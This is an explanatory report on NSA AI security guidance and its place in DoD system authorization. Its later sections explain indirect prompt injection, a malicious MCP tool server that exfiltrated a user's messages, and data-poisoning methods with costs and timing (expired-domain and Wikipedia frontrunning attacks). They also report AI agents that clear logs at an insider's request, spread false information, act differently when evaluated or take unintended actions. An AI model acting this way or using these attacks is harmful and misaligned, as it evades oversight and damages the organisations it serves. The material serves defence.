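# NSA AI Security Center guidance and its use in authorizing defense systems

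## How a defense system is authorized, and what the NSA center publishes

Before a US defense organization puts a computer system into service, a senior government official must decide that the system may run and that its remaining risk is acceptable. This decision is called an authorization to operate (ATO), and the official, who is accountable for it, is called the authorizing official. Weapons, stand-alone computers and AI systems all need an ATO.

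The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, also helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Its AI Security Center led the work on two documents that give advice on AI security, joined by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and allied agencies. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, published on April 15, 2024 (the 2024 sheet), covers running AI that somebody else built. *AI Data Security*, published on May 22, 2025 (the 2025 sheet), covers the data that AI systems learn from and work on.

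Suppose a program office, the team that acquires and fields a system for the Department of Defense (DoD), has an AI system almost ready for use. Someone there has read both sheets, and following all of the advice would take time and money. The office needs to know whether it has to follow the advice, and who decides. It can start with the authorization procedure, which DoD wrote for all kinds of digital systems before the center existed.

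Executive documents have used the name Department of War for DoD since September 2025, so the same instruction may appear under a "DoD" or a "DoW" number.

### The seven steps

DoD (2022) set out the procedure in Instruction 8510.01, *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems*. Its seven steps are prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor, which DoD adopted from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The steps are easiest to follow on a system without AI, such as a new database of truck parts that clerks at an Army depot would update with handheld scanners. This hypothetical example uses DoD's actual tasks and roles.

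Preparation happens at two levels, the organization and the system. The organization's leaders assign roles, state how much risk they will tolerate and identify safeguards that several systems can share. For the new database, the system owner, who is responsible for the system throughout its life, lists what needs protecting and registers the system. The owner also works with whoever is responsible for the information to identify what kinds the system will hold. The authorizing official draws the authorization boundary, which defines what the decision will cover. It includes the server, the database software and the scanners, but not the base network, which has its own authorization.

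The system owner and the information owner categorize the system by rating how much harm would follow if outsiders read the information (confidentiality), someone altered it (integrity), or nobody could get at it (availability). Each rating is low, moderate or high. The depot might rate confidentiality moderate, because outsiders might guess from a run of orders which units are about to move, and integrity moderate too. Availability could be low, since clerks can work from paper for a day. The authorizing official or a designated representative approves the ratings.

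The ratings determine a baseline, the system's starting set of controls. A control is a numbered security safeguard. The owner then tailors the baseline, which means adding, removing or adjusting controls for this system and recording the reasons. Some controls take the depot almost no work because the database inherits them from the data center, which already has guards and locked doors. The depot handles others itself, such as closing the accounts of clerks who leave. If the scanners cannot lock their screens, the owner can adjust the screen-lock control and record the reason and what the depot does instead. All this goes into the security plan, which the authorizing official reviews and approves.

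In the implementation step, the owner and the providers of shared safeguards put the controls in place and correct the plan wherever the finished system differs from it.

The control assessor, a person or team, then tests whether the controls work. The authorizing official selects the assessor and must ensure an appropriate degree of independence. By default, the role belongs to the chief information security officer of the DoD component (such as a military department or defense agency), who may formally delegate it. The assessor follows a plan the authorizing official has approved and can reuse earlier results, including those from developers' tests and operational tests.

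For each control, the assessor asks whether the organization has implemented it correctly, whether it operates as intended and whether it produces the desired outcome. The answers can differ: the depot may have a written rule on closing accounts and a program that applies it every night, but the assessor may still find two live accounts of clerks who left in the spring, because the personnel office sends its list late. The assessor records that finding in the security assessment report. The owner fixes what can be fixed quickly and enters the rest in a plan of action and milestones (POA&M), which tracks unresolved weaknesses and the dates for fixing them.

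The owner then submits the authorization package. In its complete form it has at least four parts:

- the security plan
- the security assessment report
- all POA&Ms
- the authorization decision document, which records the outcome

The authorizing official weighs the remaining risk and can grant an ATO, grant one with conditions, allow an interim period for testing only, or refuse. The depot might get its ATO on condition that, within 90 days, the personnel office starts sending its list daily.

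DoD requires authorizing officials to be government personnel, and they may delegate other tasks but never the authorization decision. They must have relevant expertise in the technology involved, which is easier to find for a parts database than for a language model. If the risk is high or very high, the component's chief information officer must review the case and record agreement or disagreement before the official issues the ATO. DoD also prefers to draw these officials from the senior leadership of the organizations that own the mission, instead of only from information technology offices, so that whoever accepts the risk is also affected by delays.

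Monitoring continues for the life of the system. The program manager, who runs the acquisition, oversees reviews and tests at least once a year. The assessor repeats control tests, and the owner keeps the package up to date. If the depot replaces its scanners with a model that connects over a cellular network, the people responsible have to work out how that changes the risk. The authorizing official may downgrade or revoke the authorization at any time.

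A component below the system level, such as an AI model bought to run inside a larger system may be, does not get its own ATO. Instead, it goes through a shorter procedure that DoD calls Assess Only.

NSA's role in authorization is mostly to supply information. Its Director delivers threat and risk reports to support authorization decisions. For some national security systems (federal systems that handle classified information or support military or intelligence missions), the Director also assesses security requirements and architecture, in coordination with the authorizing official. Authorizing officials must verify that their decisions incorporate the best cyber intelligence or commercial threat information available. The AI sheets arguably count as such information, though they mainly give advice on good practice. The instruction does not settle whether they count, since DoD issued it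 fourteen months before NSA founded the center.

It is unclear how long DoD will keep using the seven steps. In September 2025 it announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct with five phases and ten tenets, which MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* presented as the framework's replacement. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics professionals, reported that the release consisted of a two-page outline and a graphic, and that a government shutdown had delayed the implementation plan.

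Instruction 8510.01 has so far remained in effect despite the announcement. The *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart*, kept by the DoD cybersecurity information center CSIAC, lists no replacement through August 3, 2026. The department's own list, the DoW CIO's *Library*, still included the instruction in July 2026. On that evidence, an office preparing a package in 2026 should plan for the seven steps and watch for a change.

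### Where the controls come from

NIST Special Publication 800-53 is the catalog of controls. Each control has a two-letter code for its family and a number. For example, SI-7, in the system and information integrity family, covers the use of tools to detect unauthorized changes to software, firmware and information. Many controls have enhancements, numbered in brackets after the control, which add to or strengthen the basic safeguard. Many also contain blanks for an organization to fill, such as which files to check or how many days an unused account may stay open. DoD has set its own values for such blanks and requires its components to use them. A companion volume, SP 800-53A, gives procedures for testing each control.

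The catalog can change within a revision. In October 2023, NIST (2023) opened a two-week public comment period on one new control and two enhancements, and planned to issue them in a patch, Release 5.1.1, in early November. A package that cites only "Revision 5" therefore leaves some doubt about which version it follows.

Nobody implements the whole catalog. National security systems start with the controls in Instruction 1253 of the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), the interagency body that sets their security requirements. An earlier edition, CNSS's *Security Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2014), describes itself as a companion to SP 800-53 and covers the categorize and select steps. A notice at the front states that its standards are minimums and that a department may require more. The foreword appears under the title of National Manager,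 the role in which NSA's Director acts as technical authority for national security systems. NSA's leadership is therefore involved in documents of a very different kind from the AI sheets.

The depot's owner looks up the three ratings (moderate, moderate, low) in CNSSI 1253 to find the controls that go with them. SP 800-53 contains the full text of each control.

On October 16, 2023, DoD issued a memorandum on adopting Revision 5 of both documents. The *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) explains that the memorandum requires DoD organizations to select and implement controls as published in CNSSI 1253, whether or not their systems are national security systems. A database of truck parts therefore takes its starting set of controls from CNSSI 1253 even if it is not a national security system. The guide also confirms that AI systems need assessment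 and authorization like any others.

The program office cannot claim a different starting set of controls for its AI system by showing that the system handles nothing classified. It can still tailor the set if it gives reasons. Whether the system is a national security system matters later, in determining who may give its owner orders.

Older packages may not match the newer numbering. BAI Information Security's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5* (April 2023), a training company's preview, described a plan to transition in phases because DoD had tens of thousands of packages and could not convert them all at once.

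### The AI Security Center

General Paul Nakasone, then NSA's outgoing director, announced the center on September 28, 2023. *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, attributed the center's creation to the growing use of AI in US defense and intelligence systems. NSA placed the center inside its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, an unclassified hub where the agency and private companies share information about hacking threats.

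NSA (2024) described the center's mission as detecting and countering AI vulnerabilities; building partnerships with industry, universities, national laboratories, other agencies and selected foreign partners; developing and promoting good security practice; and keeping NSA ahead of adversaries' techniques. A military news story on the 315th Airlift Wing's site adds evaluation methodology and risk frameworks for national security agencies and the defense industry. Neither source lists authorizing individual systems among the center's tasks.

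Less is public about the center's condition in 2026. Tahira Mammen became acting chief in December 2023, according to her INSA speaker biography, *Tahira Mammen*, and by September 2024 NSA was introducing her as chief. The agency then went almost a year without permanent leadership and lost thousands of career staff as the Trump administration pressed it to shrink. By June 2026 it was filling posts again. The Record's *NSA selects new leads for key cybersecurity posts* reported that David Imbordino would head the cybersecurity directorate and Bruce Jones would head the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center.

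The same report does not name a chief or give a headcount for the AI Security Center, so it is unclear how much the departures affected it. The center still appears to matter to the agency. Darren Turner, NSA's executive director, said in May 2026 that the center and the collaboration hub were at the forefront of NSA's work, and NSA's website still listed the center in July.

Its published output is small. NSA keeps a dated list of news items that it tags as AI. Through June 2026 the list includes two information sheets that the center led and several documents that NSA issued with others:

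- November 27, 2023: *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, from NSA, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, CISA and partners, for those who build, provide or run AI systems.
- April 15, 2024: *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, the center's first release, for owners of national security systems and defense companies that run AI from outside developers.
- May 22, 2025: *AI Data Security*, from the center and partners, on protecting the data used to train and operate AI systems.
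- December 3, 2025: *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, in which NSA joined CISA, Australia's cyber agency and others, on AI in systems that control physical equipment.
- June 22, 2026: *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, a call to action on AI and cyber risk from the heads of the US, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies.

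When the 2024 sheet came out, NSA said the center planned a series with its foreign partners on data security, content authenticity, model security, identity management, model testing and red teaming (having friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses), incident response and recovery. The 2025 sheet covers data security.

### Telling NSA documents apart

A program office will also encounter other NSA documents, and it can usually tell what type of document it has from the label on the first page.

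A cybersecurity information sheet explains a topic and recommends practices. Both of the center's AI documents are information sheets, and the word "joint" means that other agencies also put their names on them. A cybersecurity advisory usually covers a particular threat, such as a hacking group or a flaw under active attack, and gives technical details and countermeasures. A configuration guide gives settings for a product or technology, including which options to switch off. These guides are easy to confuse with the security technical implementation guides (STIGs), which the Defense Information Systems Agency publishes. A directive is more like an order, because it names who must act and what they must do.

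Policy catalogs blur some of these differences. In June 2024 CSIAC replaced the entry for security configuration guides on its chart of DoD cybersecurity policy with a broader one for NSA advisories and guidance. On the November 2025 edition of the chart, that entry is one box among well over a hundred, separate from the boxes for SP 800-53, CNSSI 1253 and Instruction 8510.01. Whether a document is mandatory depends on who issued it and under what authority, not on its place on the chart or NSA's name on the cover.

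## What the 2024 guidance on deploying AI systems recommends

The 2024 sheet is eleven pages long and consists mostly of bulleted advice. The US agencies wrote it with the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It expands the parts of the November 2023 *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* that deal with deployment, operation and maintenance, so people who design and train models still need the older document.

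The center has since changed its name, and its NSA web page is titled *Super Intelligence Security Center*. The new name reflects the federal government's adoption of "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which Terrill (2026) discusses in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The center's publications through May 2026 carry the old name.

### Which systems it covers

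NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is for organizations that deploy and operate AI systems that somebody else developed. It does not apply to organizations that only use AI systems others have deployed. "AI systems" here means systems based on machine learning, which excludes software that follows hand-written rules. NSA considers the advice "most applicable" on an organization's own premises or in a private cloud, especially where the system is valuable and the threat is high.

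How fully the guidance applies therefore depends on where the system is deployed, and it does not cover an organization that does not deploy the system. Suppose the depot with the truck-parts database also wants a language model to answer mechanics' questions about repair manuals. It could get one in at least three ways.

The depot could download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, and run it on a server in its own building. The sheet clearly covers this case, though a few of the practices don't fit it well. The depot has no contract with the developer, so it cannot require anything of the developer. It also has little reason to keep the weights secret when anyone can download them. It still needs to stop people from altering its copy, and if it trains the model further on its own records, it has reason to keep the new weights secret.

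The depot could instead give its mechanics accounts on a chatbot that a vendor runs. The vendor installs, operates and updates the model, so the depot is only a user and falls outside the guidance's scope. The vendor may also fall outside it, because it developed the model itself.

The hardest case is a vendor's model in a government cloud enclave, an isolated part of a cloud provider's facilities reserved for government customers. If the depot's staff install the model there and manage the accounts, network and logs, the depot is deploying and operating it. If the cloud provider already runs the model and the depot's application only sends it questions, the provider has deployed the model and the depot has deployed only the application. NSA does not define "private cloud" or explain how to treat this split between provider and depot.

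A sensible owner would record, for each practice, whether the depot, the provider or the vendor carries it out. This fits NSA's advice to identify each party's role and how it is accountable for that role. The record may also reveal tasks that nobody is doing, such as reading the logs. Even an office outside the formal scope can draw on the guidance, which NSA described in its press release as useful to anyone bringing AI into a managed environment.

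### Securing the environment

NSA divides the practices into three groups. The first covers the environment where the AI system will run, and much of it is ordinary IT security. The organization should patch its hardware, encrypt network connections, let only approved traffic through its firewalls and require login methods that resist phishing. Whoever is responsible for the organization's overall cybersecurity should also be responsible for the AI system's.

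NSA marks many of the practices with codes from the Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a minimum set of protections that CISA and NIST recommend to all organizations. These codes are not SP 800-53 control numbers, so anyone preparing an authorization package has to match the practices to controls separately.

"Deploying AI Systems Securely" also recommends that the deploying organization require the system's main developer to provide a threat model, which describes who might attack the system, how, and with what effect. The threat model helps the deploying team decide where to put its defenses. For example, if the developer reports that one interface returns far more detail than users need, the team can close it before the system goes live.

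NSA pays special attention to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them gets the product of expensive computing and research, and possibly of sensitive training data. NSA therefore recommends restricting access to a small set of privileged users under two-person control and two-person integrity. The guidance does not define these terms, but they generally mean that nobody can reach the protected item alone and that each of the two people can notice if the other does something wrong. This guards against a disloyal administrator and an outsider who has stolen one administrator's login.

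The guidance recommends encrypting stored weights, outputs and logs, and keeping the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device, so that someone who steals a disk can't read its contents. The server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the organization then depends on access controls and isolation to protect them. NSA recommends running models inside hardened containers or virtual machines, which also make it harder for a compromised model to damage the rest of the network.

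Finally, the organization should assume that an intruder is already inside. It needs a way to block a suspicious user immediately and, in a major incident, to cut all incoming connections to the model. Cutting the connections would also harm a unit that relies on the model during operations, so it would be wise to decide in advance who may order the cutoff.

### Protecting the model and its interfaces

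The second group of recommendations is based on the premise that models are software and can contain vulnerabilities or malicious code. NSA advises organizations to inspect an imported model in a secure development zone before running it on their main network, using AI-specific scanners if they have approved any. Some model file formats can run code when opened, so an attacker could post a tampered model on a download site and gain access to every machine that loads it. Such code can do less harm in a separate zone.

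Scanners that look for malicious code are much less useful against a backdoor trained into a model's weights. Such a model might give wrong answers whenever a certain phrase appears, without containing any suspicious code. Attackers can create these backdoors by poisoning training data, which the 2025 sheet covers in more detail.

Staff need to be sure that the model they run is the one they inspected. NSA recommends using hashes and digital signatures to confirm where each file came from and that nobody has altered it. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes even slightly. A digital signature also shows who vouched for the file. These checks catch a swapped or altered file, but not a model that was already compromised when the developer signed it, because the signature will be valid. NSA also recommends archiving hashes and encrypted copies of every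 release in a tamper-proof place and keeping the keys elsewhere, so that an intruder who reaches the archive cannot decrypt the copies.

The archive also makes it easier to undo a bad update. If a new version causes problems, or if someone compromises the system, the organization should be able to return quickly to the last known good state, whose reliability depends on how well the organization tested it. NSA recommends preparing automated rollbacks and keeping a human involved as a failsafe.

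Other software reaches a model through application programming interfaces (APIs). NSA recommends that the organization control who can use them and validate all input to reduce the amount of malicious or incompatible data that gets through. Validation works well when designers know what proper input looks like. For example, a part number has a fixed length and a small set of allowed characters, so the database can reject anything else. Validation works less well for a mechanic's question to a language model, which has no such format.

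An attacker with ordinary access can also use a model's answers to reconstruct information about its training data, which is called model inversion. To make this harder, NSA recommends that APIs return only the minimum data a task needs. A model that identifies vehicles in photographs might return its best guess without its confidence scores for the alternatives. NSA also recommends logging inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and setting up automatic alerts. Very frequent or repetitive queries can be a sign of automated probing. The logs are sensitive too, because they contain whatever users typed.

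NSA uses its strongest language about storing model weights, which it says organizations should "aggressively" isolate in a protected vault, a highly restricted network zone or a hardware security module. Isolation gives an intruder who has taken over an office computer at least one more barrier to cross. Hardware security modules usually have far too little storage for a large language model, so a vault or a restricted zone is the realistic choice. NSA also recommends disabling communication hardware that the storage does not need and protecting against side channels, which let an attacker infer secrets from signals such as a machine's timing or power use.

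### Running and updating the system

Most of the third group concerns daily operation. Administrators should use multifactor authentication and privileged access workstations. These computers are reserved for administrative work, which keeps powerful accounts away from malware that arrives through email and web browsing. Backups, especially of logs, should be immutable so that an intruder cannot erase the evidence.

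The guidance recommends that organizations fully evaluate a new version of a model for accuracy, performance and security before switching to it. The new version may answer an old question differently or be vulnerable to an attack that the previous version resisted, and the earlier test results apply only to the old model. An office that accepts every vendor update could end up testing almost continuously.

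NSA also recommends that outside experts audit the system and try to break into it when it is ready to deploy, because they may find weaknesses that the organization's own staff have overlooked. Its references for this advice include a 2024 paper by Michael Feffer and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, so the agencies evidently knew that the value of such tests was in dispute.

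The last practice is secure deletion. When a process that exposed data or models ends, the organization should automatically and irretrievably delete components such as training models and cryptographic keys. This protects against someone later searching a disk or shared server for remnants. It can conflict with the advice to archive every release and keep unchangeable logs, so an owner who follows both has to decide which copies are temporary and which are records.

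### What an assessor can test

A control assessor can test some of these practices as NSA wrote them. To test two-person control, the assessor signs in as one administrator and tries to open the weights alone. To check hashes, the assessor computes the hash of the model file in use and compares it with the archived one. The assessor can also easily check whether administrators can log in without multifactor authentication, whether anyone can alter a backed-up log, and whether the team can perform a rollback when asked. For a developer's threat model or an outside tester's report, the assessor can confirm that the document is on file, but this doesn't show whether it is any good.

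Other practices are too open to test until the owner fills in the details:

| Practice | NSA's wording | What the owner has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a modified model | "Thoroughly test" | Which tests to run, which attacks to try and what result counts as a pass |
| Inspecting an imported model | "Carefully inspect" | Which scanner and file formats to use, and who approves the model |
| Protecting weights in hardware | "as feasible" | Which measures are feasible, and the reasons for leaving out the others |
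| Evaluating a new version | "within acceptable limits" | The limits for accuracy, performance and security |
| Logging the model's behavior | "intermediate states" | Which states to record, and for how long |
| Deleting components | No "remnants" | Which copies to delete, and which erasure method is good enough |

The cost of following the logging entry can vary widely depending on what "intermediate states" means. For a language model, the term could mean the documents the system looked up before answering, which are easy to store. It could also mean the numbers inside the network at each step, which would quickly fill a storage system and which few people could interpret.

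The wording is reasonably loose because the agencies were writing for many kinds of organizations and told them to adapt the advice to their own uses and threats. CISA's alert announcing the sheet, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, likewise encouraged organizations to apply it "as applicable". But if a system's owner never writes down the details, two competent assessors can reach opposite findings about the same system.

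### What the 2024 sheet leaves out

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions in text that a language model reads, and the model follows them. The 2024 sheet mentions prompt injection once, in parentheses, as an example of malicious input that validation can help stop. Validation can catch known phrases and strange formatting, but it cannot reliably separate instructions from information because a language model receives both as text.

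The attacker may not need access to the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. A forged repair manual could include a sentence telling the depot's model to recommend the wrong brake part, and that sentence would look like any other.

The sheet does not mention agents, which are AI systems that act through other software, for example by sending email, changing records or ordering parts, without a person directing each step. Prompt injection might cause an agent to order two hundred of the wrong part, where a chatbot may give a mechanic bad advice.

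NSA and its partners addressed AI agents two years later, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). CISA and the Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies also co-authored it, but the FBI did not. NSA (2026) announced the guidance on April 30 as a cybersecurity information sheet, the same type of document as the 2024 guidance, and encouraged defense organizations to adopt its measures. CISA (2026) published its notice a day later.

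NSA's list of AI-tagged news omits this guidance and a sheet the center published that May on connecting agents to tools, so an office that relies on the list to keep up will miss both.

### Five kinds of risk from agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with a scenario.

- Privilege: An organization gives a purchasing agent broad access to its contracts, email and financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and through the agent is able to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.
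- Design and configuration: A customer-support agent checks permissions once, when it starts, and keeps relying on the result. After an attacker takes over one of its components, the agent still accepts the old permissions, and the attacker can move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
- Behavior: An agent installs software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and, while it is at it, clean up the firewall logs. It does both, because its permissions allow it to.
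- Structure: Several agents pass tasks among themselves until the system runs short of resources. Some begin to produce false information, which others accept as true, and one picks a malicious tool that feeds harmful instructions back into the system.
- Accountability: A group of agents approves a wrong payment. Each made part of the decision and the logs are scattered, so investigators cannot tell which agent or design choice caused the error.

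In the first and third scenarios, someone without the necessary rights gets a program with greater rights to act for them. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. It long predates language models, but an agent that accepts requests in plain English and has access to many systems is especially useful to someone seeking access they lack.

### Privileges and identity

Much of the advice on agents resembles the rules for human staff, with tighter limits. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, backed by unique keys or certificates, so that others can tell it apart from an impostor. The organization should keep a registry of approved agents and deny access to any agent or key not on it. It should also periodically compare the registry with the agents actually running, since some agents can create others.

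An agent should have only the access its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when the job is done, instead of long-lived passwords or keys, and a fresh permission check for every request. Agents should never be able to change their own privileges. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records.

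Several of these measures would have helped in the patching scenario. Narrower permissions would have let the agent install software without giving it access to the firewall logs. Checking who made the request would have shown that the insider was not in the privileged IT group. The agencies also recommend holding every request to delete logs until a human has reviewed it.

An assessor can test much of this directly, for instance by checking that the system rejects an unregistered key. Testing how the agent will behave is much harder. The agencies warn that agents may act differently during evaluation, and that weaknesses in current methods can make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence about an agent than about a parts database. The agencies recommend varying the test conditions, trying several levels of autonomy and continuing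 to evaluate the agent throughout its development.

Testing can also be dangerous. In October 2026, NSA (2026) and other agencies released ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents under evaluation take significant real-world actions that the user did not intend.

### Connecting agents to tools

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common message format that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. The center's sheet, NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), reports that the protocol spread faster than its security developed. Authentication is optional, and many implementations keep few logs or none. A tool server that users have approved can often change what it does without new approval.

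In one demonstration, researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server advertised a harmless instruction at installation, then switched to a harmful one after its second use. The agent then exposed the user's messages without notice or approval. An assessor who had reviewed the tool at installation would have seen only the harmless instruction.

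The center recommends that organizations run tools in isolation with few permissions, sign sensitive messages and give them expiry times, and log every use of a tool with its exact parameters. It also recommends that they treat each tool's output as untrusted and check it for hidden instructions before passing it on. This addresses indirect prompt injection far more directly than anything in the 2024 sheet, though the center cautions that products for inspecting MCP traffic are still immature. When it released the newer sheet, NSA (2026) acknowledged that established cyber defenses do not adequately address the new risks.

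### Low-risk tasks only

The most restrictive advice on agents, in the introduction to the Australian Signals Directorate document, is that organizations should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On a plain reading, this would keep agents away from classified information, and so out of much of the work of national security systems.

The agencies do not define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive", and elsewhere they seem to expect wider use. They note that agents already support mission-critical work in defense. They recommend deploying agents in phases, with more access and autonomy over time, and requiring both agreement among several agents and human approval for high-stakes actions. The advice on high-stakes actions would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. Their conclusion recommends "beginning with" low-risk tasks, which suggests that riskier ones may follow.

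NSA and CISA both left the restriction out of their announcements, but the agencies have not dropped it. It still appears in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's web edition of *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified on September 10, 2026. If the depot wanted an agent to work on classified maintenance records, it could cite the advice on privileges and identity to support its design, but it would also have to explain to the authorizing official why it was departing from the advice on low-risk tasks.

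## What the 2025 guidance on AI data security recommends

A machine-learning model gets its rules from data, so anyone who can change the data can change how the model behaves. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) advises organizations on protecting the data they use to train, test and run AI systems. For the depot's repair-manual assistant, this includes the text the developer trained the model on, any maintenance records the depot uses to train it further, and the manuals the assistant looks up before answering. The depot controls the records and the manuals, but it has to rely on the developer's assurances about the original training text.

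### Audience and authors

The guidance is for organizations that use AI systems in their daily work, including defense contractors, owners of national security systems, civilian federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its audience is wider than the 2024 sheet's, which excluded organizations that only use AI others have deployed. For example, a depot that gives its mechanics accounts on a vendor's chatbot is now covered, although the only data it can protect is what the mechanics type or upload.

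When the sheet came out, NSA (2025) encouraged system owners and administrators in DoD to adopt the practices. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* also "encouraged" all four groups to implement them, but neither agency announced a requirement.

The AI Security Center wrote the sheet with CISA, the FBI and the national cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is not among them, although it had joined the 2024 sheet, as its *Joint advisory on deploying AI systems securely* announced. Neither NSA nor CISA explained its absence. It probably had no objection to the content, since in October 2025 both it and NSA endorsed guidance on AI supply chains from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) that refers readers to advice on AI data security.

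### The ten practices

| Practice | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources and provenance | Use authoritative sources where possible, and record where data came from and what happened to it |
| 2. Integrity | Use hashes to check data in storage and after transfer |
| 3. Digital signatures | Sign the original data and every revision, using quantum-resistant methods |
| 4. Trusted infrastructure | Process data in isolated enclaves, on a network that trusts no user or device by default |
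| 5. Classification and access | Label data by sensitivity and restrict access to match |
| 6. Encryption | Encrypt data in storage, in transit and during processing |
| 7. Secure storage | Use devices whose encryption meets the federal standard FIPS 140-3 |
| 8. Privacy techniques | Mask personal details, add calculated noise, or train on separate local datasets without pooling them |
| 9. Deletion | Erase drives securely before reusing or retiring them |
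| 10. Risk assessment | Keep reassessing the risks to the data as threats change |

Hashes, signatures and provenance records work best together because each makes up for a weakness in the others. Suppose the depot receives a file of 40,000 repair records for further training. It computes the file's hash on arrival, stores the value elsewhere, and computes the hash again before training starts. If anyone has changed a single digit, the two values will differ. But an intruder who can also reach the stored hash can alter the file and replace the stored hash with one computed from the altered version.

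A signature prevents this substitution. The person responsible for the file signs its hash with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. The intruder can compute a new hash but cannot sign it. NSA recommends that whoever revises the data sign the revision, which ties each change to a person. A disloyal employee with a valid key can still sign a harmful change, but the signature identifies the key's owner.

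Someone could also delete a revision and every trace of it, so NSA recommends keeping the provenance record as a signed, append-only ledger, where people can add entries but can't change old ones. In a common design, each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so rewriting an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. If the depot's model starts giving strange advice about brakes, the staff can trace which records changed and when. The ledger can't show whether a record was true when someone first entered it.

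An append-only record can also interfere with deletion, and NSA accepts that organizations may need to delete old material. The depot could delete the old repair records and keep only their ledger entries. NSA's advice on training runs is unusually definite. Organizations should check the database's certificate every time and, if the check fails, abort the training and audit the whole database.

The signatures should be quantum-resistant because common methods such as RSA depend on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. An attacker with one could work out the secret key from the public key and sign altered data in somebody else's name. This matters most for data kept in use for many years. If the depot signed its records with RSA in 2025 and still trained models on them in 2040, the signatures might no longer prove that the records were unaltered. NSA points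 to two NIST signature standards from 2024, FIPS 204 and FIPS 205, that are designed to withstand quantum attacks.

The sheet's references are worth checking before they are copied into a security plan, because at least two are wrong. The sheet gives the number of NIST's risk management framework as SP 800-3 instead of SP 800-37, and its reference for data management frameworks leads to a publication on hash-based signatures. Like the 2024 sheet, it does not name individual SP 800-53 controls.

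### Classifying what a model produces

NSA's fifth practice is to generally give an AI system's output the same classification as its input. Suppose the depot runs its assistant on a Secret network, and a mechanic asks it to summarize ten Secret readiness reports. The whole summary is then Secret, including a sentence about tire pressure that also appears in a public manual. Someone with the proper authority would have to review and release that sentence before the mechanic could use it on an unclassified network.

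NSA advises against the alternative, "a separate set of guardrails" for outputs. A filter that checked each answer would have to recognize a secret however the model had reworded it. Treating every answer as Secret is safer, but it gives reviewers more work and may tempt people to retype harmless answers.

The advice does not specify whether training data counts as input. If the depot trained the model further on Secret records, the model might repeat parts of them in reply to an unclassified question. The cautious reading is that training data counts, which would also make the model weights Secret.

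The rule can also produce a label that is too low. A model might infer when a unit will deploy from unclassified parts orders, fuel deliveries and leave schedules, and that date could be classified even though none of the inputs were. The words "in general" allow for such cases, but the depot would need its own procedure for identifying them.

### Poisoned data from the web

The rest of the guidance covers three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift. The supply chain comes first because few organizations collect all their own data. An attacker can poison data by planting harmful examples in it long before the organization that uses it receives it.

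NSA's cost figures for this attack come from Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. The paper examines ten datasets that were too large, or too difficult legally, to distribute as files. The maintainers of such a dataset publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. Some of the addresses are on domains that have expired. An attacker can buy one of these domains and put different images at the old addresses, so later users don't get the images the maintainers saw. The paper calls this split-view poisoning.

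At 2023 prices, an attacker could spend less than $60 a year on expired domains and control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset. NSA says effective poisoning usually costs roughly $1,000 and sometimes only $60. To test whether such small shares matter, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of a 400-million-image dataset and trained a model on it. The model misidentified a chosen picture 60% of the time. The researchers also bought some of the expired domains and counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned, but sent back only error messages.

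Frontrunning poisoning works on sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but many developers train models on snapshots that Wikipedia takes twice a month. If an attacker makes a bad edit just before the snapshot reaches an article, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently. The timing is predictable because the copying program goes through the articles in order at a steady pace. If the program reached an article five hours into the last snapshot, it will reach that article about five hours into the next one. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict the moment to within half an hour, and about a third of the edits that editors reversed had lasted more than an hour.

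They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the English Wikipedia this way. They calculated the figure from past editing records, without making any edits, and expected blocks and edit limits to keep a real attacker well below it. NSA overstated the result when it wrote that the analysis "demonstrated" the 6.5%.

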